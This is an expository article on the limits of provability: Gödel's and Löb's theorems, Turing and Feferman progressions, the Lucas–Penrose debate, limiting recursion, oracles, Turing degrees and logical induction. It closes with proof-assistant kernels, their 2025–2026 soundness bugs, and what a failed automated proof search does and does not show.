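Our argument that M runs forever assumed only that ZFC is consistent, and it can be carried out in ZFC + Con(ZFC). A detector based on ZFC + Con(ZFC) therefore finds h_M. But applying the same construction to this detector gives a different sentence that it misses.

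### PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA, because PA would then prove its own consistency. So if we replace ZFC with PA in the detector, the program prints nothing. For any sentence φ, PA can derive Con(PA) from "PA does not prove φ" as follows. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "PA proves φ".

1. PA proves 0 = S0 → φ, because it refutes 0 = S0.
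2. PA therefore proves □(0 = S0 → φ), by checking that proof.
3. PA proves □(0 = S0 → φ) → (□(0 = S0) → □φ), because modus ponens joins two proofs into one.
4. So PA proves □(0 = S0) → □φ, and hence ¬□φ → ¬□(0 = S0).

The sentence ¬□(0 = S0) is Con(PA).

*Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos, 1994) applies the same limit to all of mathematics, treated as a single formal theory. If that theory is consistent, mathematicians can prove that two plus two is not five, but they cannot prove that "two plus two is five" has no proof.

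PA can prove that certain sentences are unprovable in some weaker theories. For example, it proves that the sentence "0 + x = x for every x" is unprovable in Q.

Everything PA proves is true, so □φ → φ is true for every φ. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA nevertheless proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves ¬□φ. PA fails to prove φ exactly when PA + ¬φ is consistent, and PA can prove this equivalence. So PA + ¬φ proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, which means PA proves φ.

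According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb's theorem shows that PA proves every such sentence.

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that PA can nevertheless prove its own consistency if we state consistency differently. In models of PA with non-standard numbers, Con(PA) covers those numbers too, but Artemov thinks Hilbert was asking only about ordinary ones. He describes a program that takes any number n and produces a PA proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = S0, together with one PA proof that this program always succeeds. He calls the pair a *selector proof*.

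A trivial program also meets this definition. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = S0. If not, it outputs the calculation that shows this. If so, it extends that proof to a proof of the required statement, since everything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove that this program always succeeds, and an inconsistent theory would pass the same test. Artemov replies to this kind of objection that we first need a convincing mathematical proof of consistency, and that formalising it in PA only shows that it uses no stronger assumptions. In any case, a program can list selector proofs just as it lists ordinary ones. If we use them to detect unprovable sentences, and they are never wrong, our construction gives an unprovable sentence that they miss.

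### Adding the missed sentences forever

Once we find a sentence that W misses, we can add it to W's list. The new program W₁ still makes no mistakes, but we can find a sentence that it misses too, and adding that one gives W₂, and so on. A single program can run W, W₁, W₂ and all the rest side by side, but it also misses a sentence, so we can continue from there, numbering the stages after the finite ones with ordinals. As Post noted, any mechanical way of continuing the process still gives an r.e. list, and we can find a sentence that it misses.

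Turing studied the same process for theories in a 1939 paper. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ) for each n. Let T_ω contain the axioms of all these theories, let the next theory be T_ω + Con(T_ω), and so on.

Let φ be any true sentence of the form "every number passes a certain mechanical test". Turing found that we can reach a theory that proves φ by stage ω + 1, if we describe the axioms at stage ω in a suitable way. The following program lists the axioms of a theory U:

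    list the axioms of PA
    for n = 0, 1, 2, ... without end
        if n passes the test, list Con(Tₙ)
        if n fails the test, list Con(U) and stop

The program can refer to U by the recursion theorem. Since φ is true, no number fails, and U has exactly the same axioms as T_ω. Stage ω + 1 adds Con(U), and the resulting theory proves φ as follows. Suppose some number failed the test. Then Con(U) would be one of U's axioms, so U would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. This contradicts Con(U), so every number passes.

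Suppose φ is Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, this method gives a short proof of it from a true axiom. If it is false, U is inconsistent. Someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true can't tell whether U is T_ω, so the proof doesn't help them.

Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962 to every true sentence of arithmetic. At each stage he added a principle stronger than consistency: for every formula φ(x), if the previous theory proves φ(n) for a particular number n, then φ(n) is true. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give simpler proofs and find how many stages are necessary. For true sentences that begin with "for all" and have 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, ωⁿ + 1 stages are enough, but ωⁿ stages are not enough for some true sentences with 2n blocks. As in Turing's proof, the method depends on unusual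 descriptions of the axioms, which we can recognise as correct only if we already know that the sentence is true.

No program can choose the right descriptions. If a program could generate a sequence of theories that together proved every true sentence of arithmetic and no false one, it could list their theorems and so list the truths of arithmetic, which no program can do. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that some single paths through the stages lead to every arithmetical truth, but that identifying one is harder than identifying the set of truths itself. Feferman therefore emphasised that his theorem has limited significance for what we can know.

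### Do people surpass machines here?

Post concluded from his construction that "mathematical thinking is, and must remain, essentially creative", even about a fixed collection of statements such as "n is in the set that this program generates". He expected mathematicians to rely less on axioms and to return to meaning and truth.

No fixed program can complete the list of unprovable sentences, but a program can find a missed sentence by reading the text of W and writing out h_M. The difficult part is knowing that W is correct, because if it isn't, h_M may be provable. Post acknowledged that we have no general method of telling whether a list is correct. His theorem does not show that people can do this better than programs.

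The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. He claimed that for any consistent machine proposed as a model of a mathematician, there is a sentence the machine cannot prove but the mathematician can see to be true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises a version based on the second incompleteness theorem, in which people can intuit that a system is consistent although the system can't prove its own consistency.

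Hilary Putnam had already answered an argument of this kind in 1960. We can prove that if a given machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove this conditional too. To prove the Gödel sentence itself, we would need to show that the machine is consistent, which is unlikely to be possible if the machine is as complicated as a mathematician.

Experts have sometimes been wrong about consistency. Frege's system of 1893 contained a contradiction that Bertrand Russell found in 1901. Kleene and Rosser showed in 1935 that Church's logic of the early 1930s was inconsistent, and Rosser showed the same in 1942 of a system in a textbook by Quine. *Martin Davis* (2025) describes how Davis rejected Penrose's argument in two short papers. Davis believed the mind is a machine, but he thought Gödel's theorem has "nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion".

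In 1967 Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from Lucas's argument. A person could be a machine and even be sure of reasoning correctly, but could not then also know which machine they were. Suppose W lists everything that a certain mathematician will ever correctly judge to be unprovable. If she knew this about W, she could conclude that PA does not prove h_M, and W would have to list h_M, which is impossible. So if such a program exists, she can't know that it describes her.

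The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction. This does not show that everyone else is cleverer than Lucas, since we could write a similar sentence about anyone.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply a related construction to AI systems. Their system A takes a program and outputs that the program always halts, that it doesn't, or "don't know". In the simplest case, where A always halts, they write a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A outputs that the program halts, and otherwise stops. If A never gives a false answer, it cannot output that this program halts. The program therefore stops, and anyone who assumes A is accurate can easily prove that it does.

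From this they conclude that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and as capable as people on every problem. By "trusted" they mean that people assume the system is accurate. They distinguish their result from the claims of Lucas and Penrose because it depends on this assumption. A second program that assumes A is accurate could also prove that the program built to defeat A halts. So the result limits what A can do about that program, but it does not show that people can do something no machine can.

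Feferman's mid-1990s review of Penrose's second book identified several errors in its treatment of logic and questioned its picture of mathematical reasoning. Even if mathematicians follow rules, they don't usually work by listing the consequences of fixed axioms. He later suggested that they use open-ended principles, such as induction for any property they come to understand, including properties they can't yet express. People could then follow finitely many rules without being equivalent to any one formal system.

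Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are Diophantine problems that people can never solve, or both.

Suppose that every statement of the form "this machine never halts" that people could ever prove, given unlimited time, is true. If no program can list these statements, then people can do something that no machine can. If a program can list them, our construction gives a machine that never halts, although nobody could ever prove it. By Matiyasevich's theorem, the statement that this machine never halts is equivalent to the statement that a particular Diophantine equation has no solution.

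Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that there are no such unsolvable problems, but he did not claim that his theorems prove this. His argument also assumes that there is a definite set of statements that people could ever prove, which is doubtful if people can keep adopting new axioms without a fixed rule for choosing them.

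## What changes if a machine may revise its answers or consult an oracle?

All the programs so far that listed unprovable sentences had to be right the first time. If we allow corrections, a very simple program gets every sentence of arithmetic right in the end:

    on input A:
        print "unprovable"
        for each text, in order of length
            if it is a PA proof of A, print "provable" and stop

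For S0 + S0 = SS0, the program changes its answer by the time it has checked all texts of 221 symbols, the length of the eleven-line proof. For Goodstein's theorem, it prints "unprovable" and never changes its answer. It can also be wrong for a very long time. We constructed a program M that halts, although PA has no proof of this with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols or fewer. Given the sentence "M halts", the program above keeps the answer "unprovable" while it checks every text up to that length.

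The answer "provable" is always final. The answer "unprovable" may be final too, but no program can compute, for every sentence, a stage after which that answer will not change, because such a program could be used to decide provability.

The order of the two answers matters. Suppose a program started with "provable", changed to "unprovable" at most once, and was always right in the end. We could run it on all sentences side by side and print each one when its answer changed. That would list the sentences PA does not prove, which no program can do.

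### Answers that settle down

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied machines that may revise their answers in general. Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965) considers programs that produce an endless sequence of guesses. A program solves a problem *in the limit* if, from some point on, all its guesses are the same and correct. Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) describes a Turing machine that prints "yes" and "no" finitely many times, with the last answer always correct. Someone who always trusts the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, but is "never sure" that the mistakes are over.

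A program can compute busy beaver numbers in the limit by running all n-state machines side by side and taking the longest halting run so far as its current guess.

Putnam also asked which problems a program can solve with at most a fixed number of changes to its answer, whatever the input. They are exactly the ones we can build from r.e. sets with "and", "or" and "not". One example is the set of sentences that PA + Con(PA) proves but PA does not. A program can start with "no", change to "yes" if it finds a proof in PA + Con(PA), and change back to "no" if it later finds one in PA. For Con(PA), the answer changes to "yes" and stays there.

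### Σ1, Π1 and the levels above

Logicians classify problems by the quantifiers needed to state them. A set is Σ1 if x belongs to it exactly when, for *some* number y, the pair (x, y) passes a mechanical test. The Σ1 sets are the r.e. sets. A set is Π1 ("pi-one") if x belongs to it exactly when the pair passes such a test for *every* y, so the Π1 sets are the complements of the r.e. sets. Provability in PA is Σ1 because a sentence is provable when some number codes a proof of it, and unprovability is therefore Π1.

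A Σ1 set A is *Σ1-complete* if, for every r.e. set B, some program translates each x so that x is in B exactly when its translation is in A. Myhill's theorem about creative sets uses translations of this kind. *Π1-complete* is defined the same way, with Π1 sets for both A and B. Speranski (2016) describes complete sets as the hardest of their kind, and gives the halting problem as the standard Σ1 example and its complement as the standard Π1 example.

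Provability in PA is Σ1-complete. Given a recursively enumerable set B and a number x, let M be the machine that lists B and halts if x appears. PA proves h_M, the sentence "M halts", exactly when M halts, and so exactly when x is in B. The same translation shows that unprovability is Π1-complete. For example, if M instead searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true exactly when PA does not prove h_M.

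The next levels use two kinds of quantifier:

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some y passes the test | PA proves A |
| Π1 | every y passes the test | PA does not prove A |
| Σ2 | for some y, every z passes the test | program p runs forever on some input |
| Π2 | for every y, some z passes the test | program p halts on every input |

In the last row, y is an input and z is a number of steps.

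Even a program that may revise its answers cannot solve the last problem. Suppose G produced an endless sequence of guesses about each program and always settled on the right answer to "does it halt on every input?" We could write a program q that uses its own text:

    on input n:
        for t = n, n + 1, n + 2, ... without end
            if G's t-th guess about q is "no", stop

If G settled on "yes", q would run forever on every large enough input, so "yes" would be wrong. If G settled on "no", q would find a "no" after every starting point and halt on every input, so "no" would be wrong too.

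Putnam proved that a program can solve a problem in the limit exactly when the problem is both Σ2 and Π2. If a program's guesses settle, the right answer is "yes" when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ2 condition. Equivalently, it is "yes" when every stage has a later "yes", which is a Π2 condition.

For the converse, suppose the problem is both. Then there are two endless series of tests, one for "yes" and one for "no", and some number passes every test in the series for the correct answer. The program orders the candidates as follows: 0 as a witness for "yes", 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 1 for "no" and so on. It always guesses the answer supported by the first candidate that has not yet failed a test. Every false candidate eventually fails, so the program settles on the first true one.

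We can reach higher levels of the arithmetic hierarchy by taking a limit of limits. Given a program p and numbers s and t, we can check whether p halts on every input up to s within t steps. For each s, as t grows, the result of this check eventually stops changing and correctly tells us whether p halts on all inputs up to s. As s grows, these final results also stop changing and tell us whether p halts on every input. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) showed that repeating Gold's operation produces every level of the hierarchy above the first. No fixed number of repetitions is enough for all the truths of arithmetic, because a sentence can have any number of alternating quantifiers.

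### An oracle for PA

A machine could also go beyond ordinary programs by consulting an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that always answers one kind of question correctly. Turing introduced oracles in a 1939 paper. In the forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know*, Vladimir Slepnev asks what we could do with an oracle that determines whether PA proves any given sentence.

An oracle for provability in PA would let us solve the halting problem. For any machine M, let h_M be the arithmetic sentence expressing that M halts. PA proves h_M exactly when M halts, so we only have to ask the oracle about h_M.

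In the other direction, an oracle for the halting problem answers every question about provability in PA. Given a sentence, we write a machine that searches for a proof of it and halts if it finds one, then ask the oracle whether the machine halts. The same works for ZFC and for any other theory whose axioms a program can list. So an oracle for provability in PA also answers every question about provability in ZFC. For example, let M list the theorems of ZFC and halt if the continuum hypothesis appears. PA's language cannot express the continuum hypothesis, but asking the oracle whether PA proves h_M tells us whether ZFC proves the continuum hypothesis.

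One commenter objected that PA cannot prove that a machine searching for a contradiction in PA runs forever. Others replied that the oracle only has to report that PA does *not* prove that the machine halts, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

ZFC is still the stronger theory. If ZFC proves a sentence, PA proves that ZFC proves it, because "ZFC proves this sentence" is then a true Σ1 sentence, but PA may not prove the sentence itself. Another commenter said that stronger systems do not know more than weaker ones but have "more confidence".

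The post originally made the same claim for any formal system that has a model containing the ordinary whole numbers. A commenter pointed out that this condition is too weak. For the argument to work, the system must prove every true statement that a particular run halts after a particular number of steps, and every Σ1 sentence it proves must be true (Σ1-soundness). PA + ¬Con(PA) has a model containing the ordinary numbers, but it falsely proves that the search for a contradiction in PA halts. An oracle for this theory would therefore mislead anyone who used Slepnev's method to ask about that search.

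We can still use such an oracle if we ask a different question. Let T be any consistent theory in PA's language that contains PA and has axioms a program can list. Recall that PA proves the sentence s_p if program p outputs 1 on its own text, and refutes it if p outputs 0. Given a machine M, we write a program q:

    on input p:
        run M and the enumerator for T side by side
        if M halts, output 1 and stop
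        if the enumerator prints s_p, output 0 and stop

When q runs on its own text, it cannot output 0, because T would then prove s_q while PA, and therefore T, refuted it. So if M halts, q outputs 1, and T proves s_q. If M never halts, T cannot prove s_q, because q would then output 0. T therefore proves s_q exactly when M halts. The argument assumes only that T is consistent. Cheng reaches the same conclusion for every consistent theory that has listable axioms and can interpret R, a theory even weaker than Q.

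Putnam noted that the problems solvable in the limit, by a machine that may revise its answers, are exactly those that a program can decide with a halting oracle. With such an oracle, we can find out whether a guess is final by asking whether a search for a later change ever succeeds. Conversely, a program without an oracle can imitate one that has a halting oracle. It assumes that each machine the oracle program asks about runs forever, and starts again with a corrected answer whenever one halts. After finitely many corrections, all the answers it uses are right.

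### Are all undecidable theories equally hard?

Two sets have the same *Turing degree* if an oracle for either one lets a program decide the other. The sets of theorems of PA, Q, ZFC and pure first-order logic all have the same degree as the halting problem, written 0′ ("zero-prime"). In 1944 Post asked whether any undecidable r.e. set has a lower degree.

Albert Muchnik in 1956 and Richard Friedberg in 1957 independently proved that such sets exist by constructing two r.e. sets A and B, neither of which a program can decide with an oracle for the other. Neither set is decidable, because a program with an oracle for the other could then decide it. Neither has degree 0′, because an oracle for it would then let a program decide every r.e. set, including the other.

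The construction has one task for each pair of program and oracle. To defeat a program that uses B to decide A, we pick a number x that is not yet in A and run the program on x with the members of B listed so far. If it outputs that x is not in A, we put x into A and try to keep out of B every number that the program looked up and did not find there, so that its wrong answer stands. If the program never gives that output, we leave x out of A, and the program fails to give the right answer for x.

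Another task may need to put one of the protected numbers into B. We therefore rank the tasks and let each one undo only the work of tasks below it, which then restart with new numbers. The first task never restarts, the second restarts at most once and the third at most three times. Every task restarts only finitely many times, so every program fails. Mathematicians call this technique the *priority method*.

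Feferman applied these questions to formal theories, where Post's subject had begun. In *Degrees of unsolvability associated with classes of formalized theories*, he proved in 1957 that for every r.e. set A there is a theory with listable axioms whose theorems have the same degree as A. David Mumford proved this independently.

A simple theory shows how this is possible. Let its language have only the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, …, each standing for a statement that is true or false, together with "and", "or" and "not". Its axioms are the bₙ for which n is in A. The theory proves bₙ exactly when n is in A, so deciding its theorems is at least as hard as deciding A. It is no harder, because any sentence contains only finitely many of the symbols. With an oracle for A, we can set those that are axioms to true and check whether the sentence is true for every setting of the others.

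This theory has decidable extensions, such as the one that adds every bₙ as an axiom. *Degrees of formal systems* strengthened Feferman's result by showing that whenever A is undecidable, the theory can be chosen to be essentially undecidable, meaning that no consistent extension in its language is decidable. By the argument about s_q, a theory with a degree between the decidable sets and 0′ cannot contain even Q. According to a comment on Slepnev's post, finding a natural problem of intermediate degree has long been an open question.

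### Tossing coins

No program can produce a complete, consistent extension of PA. A program with a halting oracle can, using the same method that completes any consistent, decidable theory. Jockusch and Soare (1972), who credit Dana Scott and Stanley Tennenbaum, state that no complete extension of PA has an r.e. degree below 0′. Some completions are easier than the halting problem, but they are still not computable, and their degrees are not r.e.

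Letting a program toss a coin whenever it has to choose does not help it solve problems that have a single right answer. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes*, recall a theorem that Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in the 1950s. If a coin-tossing program has a positive probability of producing a particular infinite sequence, an ordinary program can produce it too. But PA has many completions, and the theorem does not rule out a program that reaches one by luck and produces a different one each time.

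Some other theories do allow this. Levin's *Forbidden Information* mentions a theory that no program can complete but that random choices complete with probability 99%. We can build one from the symbols b₁, b₂ and so on, divided into blocks with n + 7 symbols in block n. If program n, run on its own text, outputs a pattern of true and false for block n, we add an axiom that excludes that pattern.

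If a program could complete this theory, we could write another program that takes the text of program n and outputs the completion's pattern for block n. Run on its own text, this second program would output the completion's pattern for its own block. But the theory excludes that pattern, so no program can complete the theory. Random choices match the excluded pattern in block n with probability at most 1/2ⁿ⁺⁷. These probabilities sum to at most 1/128 over all blocks, so random choices avoid every excluded pattern with probability above 99%.

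A coin-tossing program has probability zero of producing a complete, consistent extension of PA, as Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972. We can show this with a vote. Suppose the probability were positive. By a theorem of Henri Lebesgue, it would be over 90% after some finite sequence of opening tosses. We build those tosses into the program.

To classify a program p, we simulate all possible outcomes of the remaining tosses in parallel. We stop when outcomes with a total probability of 20% have produced s_p, or outcomes with a total probability of 20% have produced ¬s_p, and we answer with whichever sentence reached 20%. If p outputs 1 on its own text, PA proves s_p, so every successful run produces s_p. The runs that produce ¬s_p then have a total probability below 10%, so we answer s_p. If p outputs 0, we answer ¬s_p for the same reason. We always stop, because every successful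 run produces one or the other. An ordinary program can carry out this procedure, so it would separate the programs that output 1 on their own text from those that output 0, which we have shown to be impossible.

Bienvenu and Porter call the completions of PA a "deep" class, which is a stronger property. The probability of getting even the first n choices right falls towards zero as n grows, and we can compute a limit on how slowly it falls.

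### Probabilities for independent sentences

A program can also give each sentence a probability and keep adjusting it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that does this for every sentence of PA. The algorithm treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, a slow search adds new theorems, such as those with proofs of at most n symbols, and the prices change.

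The prices must be set so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits the market. A trader *exploits* the market if the values of its shares, taken over every world that remains possible, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A *world* is a way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it remains possible if it agrees with the theorems found so far. For example, if 1 + 1 = 2 stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the search had found a proof, each further share would bring a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the condition rules this out.

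*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays only when someone proves the sentence. That market would price provability, so an independent sentence and its negation would both be worthless. In the logical induction market, each world makes either the sentence or its negation true. If they cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents and own a pair worth $1 in every world. The sum of the two prices must therefore approach $1.

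Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges. A price that kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. The limit is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence.

For an independent sentence, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a trader has $1 and spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares without spending more than $1. Since no proof refutes the sentence, there is always a possible world in which each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market. The limit is therefore above 0, and the same argument for the negation shows that it is below 1. If PA is consistent, the limiting price of Con(PA) is also below 1.

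The prices separate provable, refutable and independent sentences only in the limit. A sentence priced at 60 cents on day one million may be proved the next day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the sequence still meets the condition if we replace all the prices on any finite number of days with nonsense. Waiting for the prices to settle does not work, because we cannot compute how long that takes.

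This follows from another of their results. If PA does not prove a sentence, the limit of its price is at least C/2ᵏ below 1, where C is a fixed positive number and k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence, in a suitable coding. The price of a theorem has limit 1. We can compute an upper bound on k from the sentence's length, and so a minimum gap between 1 and the limit if PA does not prove the sentence. If we could also compute a day by which the price's distance from its limit was much smaller than this gap, we could tell whether PA proves the sentence, and provability would be decidable.

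No other finite-stage rule for reading the prices could certify every independent sentence and no others. The algorithm is computable, so such a rule would let a program list exactly those sentences, which no program can do.

A logical inductor can learn to predict a pattern of theorems before their proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a much simpler method, which assigns 0 to every sentence and changes it to 1 when a proof appears, also gets theorems right in the limit. But it learns nothing before the proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and PA can prove this for each particular input by tracing the program's run, but cannot prove it in general. As n grows, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1, even if the run itself would take far longer than n days. The result applies to sequences of theorems that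 a polynomial-time program can generate, and does not give a date by which the prices become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

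## What do proof assistants and automated provers do when there is no proof?

Logical inductors are too slow to use, so mathematicians rely on two other kinds of program. A *prover* searches for a proof of a given statement. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, checks proofs that people or provers have written. If a statement has no proof, the assistant works as usual and rejects every attempt, while the prover often keeps searching until it runs out of time.

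### Why a prover can use any method

A proof assistant's *kernel* makes the final decision about a proof. A prover can use heuristics or a language model's guesses, because the kernel checks the proof it produces. A bad guess wastes time, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* concludes that we can ignore bugs in the search and rely only on the kernel, which is relatively small.

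Isabelle protects theorems with a design that goes back to Robin Milner. "Theorem" is a type of data that only the kernel's functions can create, by applying the rules of logic. Other programs can call these functions in any order but can't make a theorem any other way, so Isabelle doesn't need to store the proof. Lean and Rocq do store it, so independent programs can recheck it.

### Kernel errors in 2025 and 2026

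The *Collatz conjecture* says that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and otherwise multiplying it by 3 and adding 1, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, produced with help from AI, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong.

Lean lets users define a type of data by listing the ways to build its members. For example, the natural numbers are built from 0 and "the next number after". A definition may pass a parameter to another type that never uses that parameter. In some of these cases the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it, and an invalid expression there led to a proof of a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies every statement, one could have used the error to "prove" the Collatz conjecture. Kiran Gopinathan reported the error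 on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The disproof had also passed an independent checker called nanoda. That version of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated error that made it wrongly accept the expression Lean's kernel had skipped. The release notes from Lean (2026) advise anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both programs.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, blames the amount of material in such kernels. In set theory, one can derive recursive definitions and similar tools from a few axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't cause a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build many of these tools into the kernel. Paulson also doubted the value of independent checkers, since he knew of no case where one had caught an error that got past an assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several.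 Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped search Lean's kernel for further errors with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all the errors they found. But these cases came from a deliberate search, so they don't show that independent checkers have kept anyone from accepting a false theorem in practice.

Other errors of the same period had different causes:

- An earlier release note from Lean credits Patrick Hulin with finding a kernel error with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it.
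- Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that uses an error in the function Lean uses to cut pieces out of strings. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can also trust the result of compiled code, and the false proof relied on this.
- Rocq has a check that prevents paradoxes like Russell's, and users can switch it off inside one module. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72714 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the kernel left it off after the module closed, which allowed a proof of a contradiction.
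- Users of Isabelle and Lean can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and carry on. A full build should reject these gaps, but Isabelle2025-1 let them through. As Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, reports, a new version replaced it in January.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean that has a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model of set theory, so it assumes that this set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by the second incompleteness theorem, if Lean's rules are consistent, Lean cannot prove that they are.

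### Does checking always end?

A checker for PA only compares lines with patterns, but Lean's kernel also computes. A Lean proof that 1 + 1 = 2 can be the single word `rfl`, which makes the kernel compute both sides and check that they agree. Expressions that agree in this way are *definitionally equal*. This one-word proof replaces the eleven lines we needed in PA, but the checker now has to carry out computations, which don't always end.

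Most recursive functions in Lean terminate, because Lean accepts one only with a proof that the recursion stops. In a forum thread, Vergo (2025), *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?*, the logician Mario Carneiro explains that Lean finds some of these proofs by itself and otherwise requires the user to supply one. The kernel then only has to check the finished proof.

There is a loophole, however. Call a number *accessible* if all larger numbers are accessible, where a number counts only once all the larger ones do. No natural number is accessible, because there is no largest one to begin with. But a proof may assume that 0 is accessible, just as proofs by contradiction start from false assumptions. Under this assumption, Lean allows a function that always moves on to a larger number:

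f(n) = f(n + 1) if machine M runs for at least n steps, and f(n) = 0 otherwise.

If M halts, f(0) reduces to f(1), f(2) and so on until n exceeds the length of M's run and the value is 0, so f(0) and 0 are definitionally equal. If M never halts, the computation never reaches 0, and f(0) and 0 are not definitionally equal. A program that could always decide definitional equality would therefore solve the halting problem. Carneiro (2024) gives this construction in his slides for *Lean4Lean*.

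The case where M never halts is the hard part of the proof, because one has to show that the false assumption doesn't make everything definitionally equal. In 2024 Carneiro reported a gap in his proofs of some basic theorems about Lean's equality, though he still believed the theorems. He says that type checking is decidable in Rocq, which is very similar to Lean.

Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found another kind of endless computation in Lean's theory, which needs no false assumption. In many such cases the kernel gives up when it reaches a limit on time or depth, though not every part of it has such a limit. Carneiro wrote a checker that stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of its main functions, which is enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The kernel's test for definitional equality is meant to accept only expressions that are definitionally equal,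 but it misses some. For example, it may accept that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c unless the user writes in the intermediate step. Lean's kernel may therefore reject a text that is correct by Lean's ideal rules, so its rejection is weaker evidence of an error than a rejection by a PA checker.

The set of theorems that follow from the ideal rules is still r.e., because a program can list them by dovetailing. At stage n, it runs the checker on every text of up to n symbols for at most n steps each. Requiring each proof to state how many steps its computations take would make checking decidable again.

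### What a failed search shows

Tristan Stérin and Yannick Forster gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 260 lemmas of the Rocq proof that determines BB(4), and it proved 258 of them (Stérin 2026, *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*). The other two also have proofs, because the finished Rocq proof includes them.

Running a prover again after it fails often helps. *Leanstral 1.5* reports that Mistral's prover scored 28.9 on one benchmark with one attempt per problem and 43.2 with eight. About a third of the higher score therefore comes from problems on which a single attempt tends to fail.

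A search can end in several ways, and they show different things:

| What happens | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The prover finds a proof that the kernel accepts | The statement is provable |
| It finds a proof of the negation | The statement is unprovable, if the axioms are consistent |
| It finds a world where the axioms hold and the statement fails | The statement is unprovable |
| A complete method runs out of new consequences | The statement is unprovable |
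| It rules out every text of up to n symbols | Any proof has more than n symbols |
| It runs out of time or memory | Nothing about whether a proof exists |

The fourth row describes *saturation*, where a prover stops because it can derive nothing new. Many provers for first-order logic use the resolution method, which adds the negation of the statement to the axioms and derives consequences until it finds a contradiction. Take the axioms "Tom is a cat" and "every cat is an animal", and the statement "Tom is grey". The prover adds "Tom is not grey", derives "Tom is an animal", and stops because its rules give nothing else. Resolution always finds a contradiction if there is one, so "Tom is grey" has no proof from these axioms. No prover can stop this way on every unprovable statement, because it would then decide provability in first-order logic, which is impossible. Many provers also skip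 steps that a proof might need, to save time, and when one of these stops without a contradiction, the statement may still have a proof.

The last row covers most failures. A modern prover doesn't try every text in order, so a time-out doesn't rule out even a short proof.

### False statements and independent ones

AI provers train on huge numbers of formal statements, and many of these are false because a language model mistranslated them. The 2024 DeepSeek-Prover paper reports that at least a fifth of its translated statements were wrong. DeepSeek-Prover searches for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation in parallel, and stops when it finds either.

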